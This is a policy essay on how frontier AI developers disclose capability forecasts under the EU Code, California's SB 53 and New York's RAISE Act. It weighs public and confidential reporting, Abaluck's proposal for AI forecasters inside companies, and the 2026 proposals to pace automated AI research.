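California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

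| Rules | What developers must disclose by the time of release | What they must report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice of large models; estimated timing of the next risk tier; a full report to the AI Office | Serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety policy; a public report on each new model; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
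| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety policy and model reports, much as in California | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

Neither state requires a company to estimate when its models will reach a dangerous level, and the safety policies that both require are based on conditions rather than dates. California's summaries of internal use come closest to advance warning because they can cover models that the public can't yet use, though they assess models that already exist. Companies normally send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months.

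California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This suits forecasts because it allows for honest error. A company that honestly and reasonably expected a dangerous ability in 2029 would be safe if it arrived in 2027. If the company had published 2029 while privately expecting 2027, it might be liable. Securities law makes a similar distinction for statements to investors, but California's rule isn't limited to investors. A company can avoid the legal risk by not publishing a date.

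A company could use one safety policy in both Europe and America. METR (2025) wrote an example policy, based mainly on the EU Code, with a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". If a company also used this structure for the policy it has to publish in California, the public would see the same estimate as the AI Office, though no law requires the company to do this.

### Sharing plans before training

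Belfield suggests that before a large training run, companies disclose the training dates, the expected capability level, the amount of computing power, the type of training data and whether the model will approach a risk threshold. They would also name the teams that will test the model and state how many weeks those teams will have. The stated testing time is effectively a safety milestone, and outsiders could easily check it later.

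Belfield proposes that companies give different audiences different amounts of detail. For example, a company could tell the government exactly which security protections it has, but tell the public only that they are good enough to meet its commitments, because a full public description would help attackers.

The hardest decision is whether to disclose dates, because the advance notice that helps schools and testers prepare would also help a competitor that wanted to release first. Belfield concludes that these benefits and drawbacks "must be weighed against one another" but does not say which are greater.

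Competition law also limits how companies can share forecasts. If a few rivals privately exchange release dates, regulators may suspect them of colluding. Belfield thinks companies avoid this problem by publishing the information or giving it to a government. Companies that make joint forecasts under the EU Code would probably be wise to have a third party collect their estimates and share only the combined result.

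*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of upcoming training runs, including the computing power, data and training methods. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, accidents and safeguards. A developer would get its rivals' safety information only if it shared its own, which would give it a reason to take part.

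This arrangement gives rivals the information most likely to help them be careful and withholds what is most likely to help them race, but the two kinds overlap. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear who should receive it. They also say that a government needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence before it can use such reports, and they expect this capacity to take significant time to build. Two of the ten researchers worked at Google DeepMind and another did the work there, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept.

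Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball favour telling the public. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but agreed that democratic debate about AI is impossible if people don't know what companies are building. Their proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation would have a company announce that its model had reached a major new capability without revealing how. They worry about a future in which only AI companies and a few senior officials know about extremely powerful systems. A rule that sends forecasts only to governments would not prevent that.

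They also suggest that a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. The public could still prepare, and the company would attract less attention. Anonymity would work poorly, though, because there are only a handful of leading developers, and the others could probably guess whose model it was. Withholding the name would also make it harder to hold anyone to account.

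### Independent forecasters inside companies

These proposals all rely on what the developer chooses to report. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes instead that a government or outside agency make the forecasts. The agency would run several AI models inside secure systems at each company, where they could read but not change the company's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. Human forecasters with strong track records would add their own estimates less often.

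If the combined probability rose above a set level, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing development. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The AI forecasters would send out only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator, so that one company's model couldn't pass another company's secrets to its own developer.

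The forecasts would have to be very specific. In one of Abaluck's examples, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in an incident in which access to the model was a substantial factor. This wording leaves much less to argue about than "a system that could enable catastrophic harm".

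The plan has an advantage over company forecasts because the forecaster doesn't raise money or sell the model. But current AI forecasters may not be accurate enough. Abaluck measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). By this measure, the best AI models are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than people with proven forecasting records. Inside information might make the models as accurate as these people, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

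Scores for ordinary events are also a poor guide to how well someone predicts disasters. If the true risk of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who estimates 0.1% will on average score only about 0.00008 worse than one who estimates 1%. In Abaluck's data, two ordinary AI models differed by 0.015, almost 200 times as much. A forecaster could therefore underestimate the risk tenfold without anyone noticing from the scores.

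Abaluck would test the forecasters on events more frequent than mass deaths, such as release dates, test scores and small security incidents. This would expose bad forecasters, but someone who predicts release dates well might still be poor at predicting mass deaths. Also, if a training run is stopped because of a forecast, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

Companies would have a strong reason to keep alarming evidence from the forecasters. Abaluck recommends audits and penalties for deliberate concealment, up to criminal prosecution. Less deliberate methods would be harder to punish. Staff could discuss a worrying result aloud instead of writing it down, or wait a month before running a test that might raise the probability.

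The level of risk that should trigger action is also unsettled. Abaluck thinks a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves lower levels for later analysis. Almost everyone would accept action at 10%, so the political argument would be about whether to stop a valuable project at 0.5%.

### The 2026 proposals to track and pace AI research

During 2026, developers began asking for rules on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI called for a legal requirement to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would produce measurements rather than predictions, but outside forecasters have found measurements more useful than the dates companies predict. It would also help companies that are willing to publish, because their rivals would have to publish too.

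In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a November essay, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

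Amodei's plan would make capability forecasts far more important, because a government deciding whether to block a training run has no finished model to test and must rely on a forecast of what the run will produce. Most of the evidence for that forecast would come from the company that wants to train the model. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the forecast it gives the government matches the one its researchers use, which nobody can do from a published summary.

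Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would have unusual influence over rules that it helped to design. But a waiting period for much stronger models would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. Whether the rules protected those companies would depend on details such as the size at which they begin to apply.

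Keeping forecasts secret would make regulatory capture harder to detect. If a company told officials that a training run was safe and the officials approved it, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had examined the forecast or simply accepted it. Public measurements like those OpenAI proposes would give critics something to compare with the regulator's decisions.

### Whether confidential guidance works better

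Giving forecasts to regulators in confidence helps most with the worry that publishing them makes rivals speed up. Competitors can't react to a date they never see, and a company can give a regulator specific plans that it would never publish. But confidentiality also keeps competitors from seeing reassuring forecasts. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has evidence about its competitors, and a confidential forecast from OpenAI would give it none. A regulator that received every company's estimates could help by telling them all, for example, that no developer expected to automate its research within a year. It would need the companies' permission or new legal powers to do this, and the message would have to be vague enough not to reveal any company's specific forecast.

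Companies can still skew forecasts they give in confidence, though perhaps in a different direction from public ones. A company raising money gains if people think powerful AI is close. A company reporting to a safety regulator may gain if officials think the next risk tier is far away, since that postpones scrutiny. But a short timeline helps a company that wants power plants or export controls, as Anthropic did when it gave the US government its 2025 forecast.

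Regulators can catch some of this by comparing what a company tells different audiences. Anthropic told investors in November that it expected future models to meet its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The AI Office could check whether the company's estimates under the EU Code match that statement. It can also ask for the reasoning behind an estimate, which the public can't. But the company still defines its own tiers, and it could set the next one so high that it could honestly forecast a distant date for reaching it.

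Officials are probably less likely than the public to misread a forecast, because a specialist at the AI Office has time to read the whole probability distribution. Australian borrowers remembered "2024" and forgot the condition attached to it. However, outsiders cannot correct a confidential forecast that is badly wrong. When Anthropic published its expectation of powerful AI by early 2027, Greenblatt worked out what it implied and explained why he thought that timeline was unlikely. If the forecast were confidential, the AI Office would have to do that analysis itself, and it may not have the staff.

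The biggest drawback of giving forecasts only to regulators is that most of the people who need to prepare aren't regulators. Hospitals have to strengthen their computer systems, universities have to decide what to teach, and workers have to decide whether to retrain. A government could warn them without naming its source, but it might hesitate for fear of causing alarm or revealing a company's plans. Voters also can't press a government to act on a warning they haven't heard.

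A developer could avoid much of this by giving the regulator a more detailed forecast than the public. Lab X could tell the public that its models will more likely than not pass a dangerous cyber tier by the end of 2028. It could give the regulator the full probability distribution, the planned training runs behind it and any dissenting internal estimates. A hospital would learn enough from the public forecast to start preparing, but a rival would learn little that it couldn't guess from Lab X's data centres.

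The regulator could publish the detailed forecast after a delay. The US Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when they can no longer move markets. AI plans go out of date much faster, so a year or 18 months might be enough. Outsiders could then score the company's record and see whether the regulator had taken the warnings seriously. Companies might respond by giving vaguer forecasts, so the regulator would have to require probabilities, which the EU Code leaves optional.
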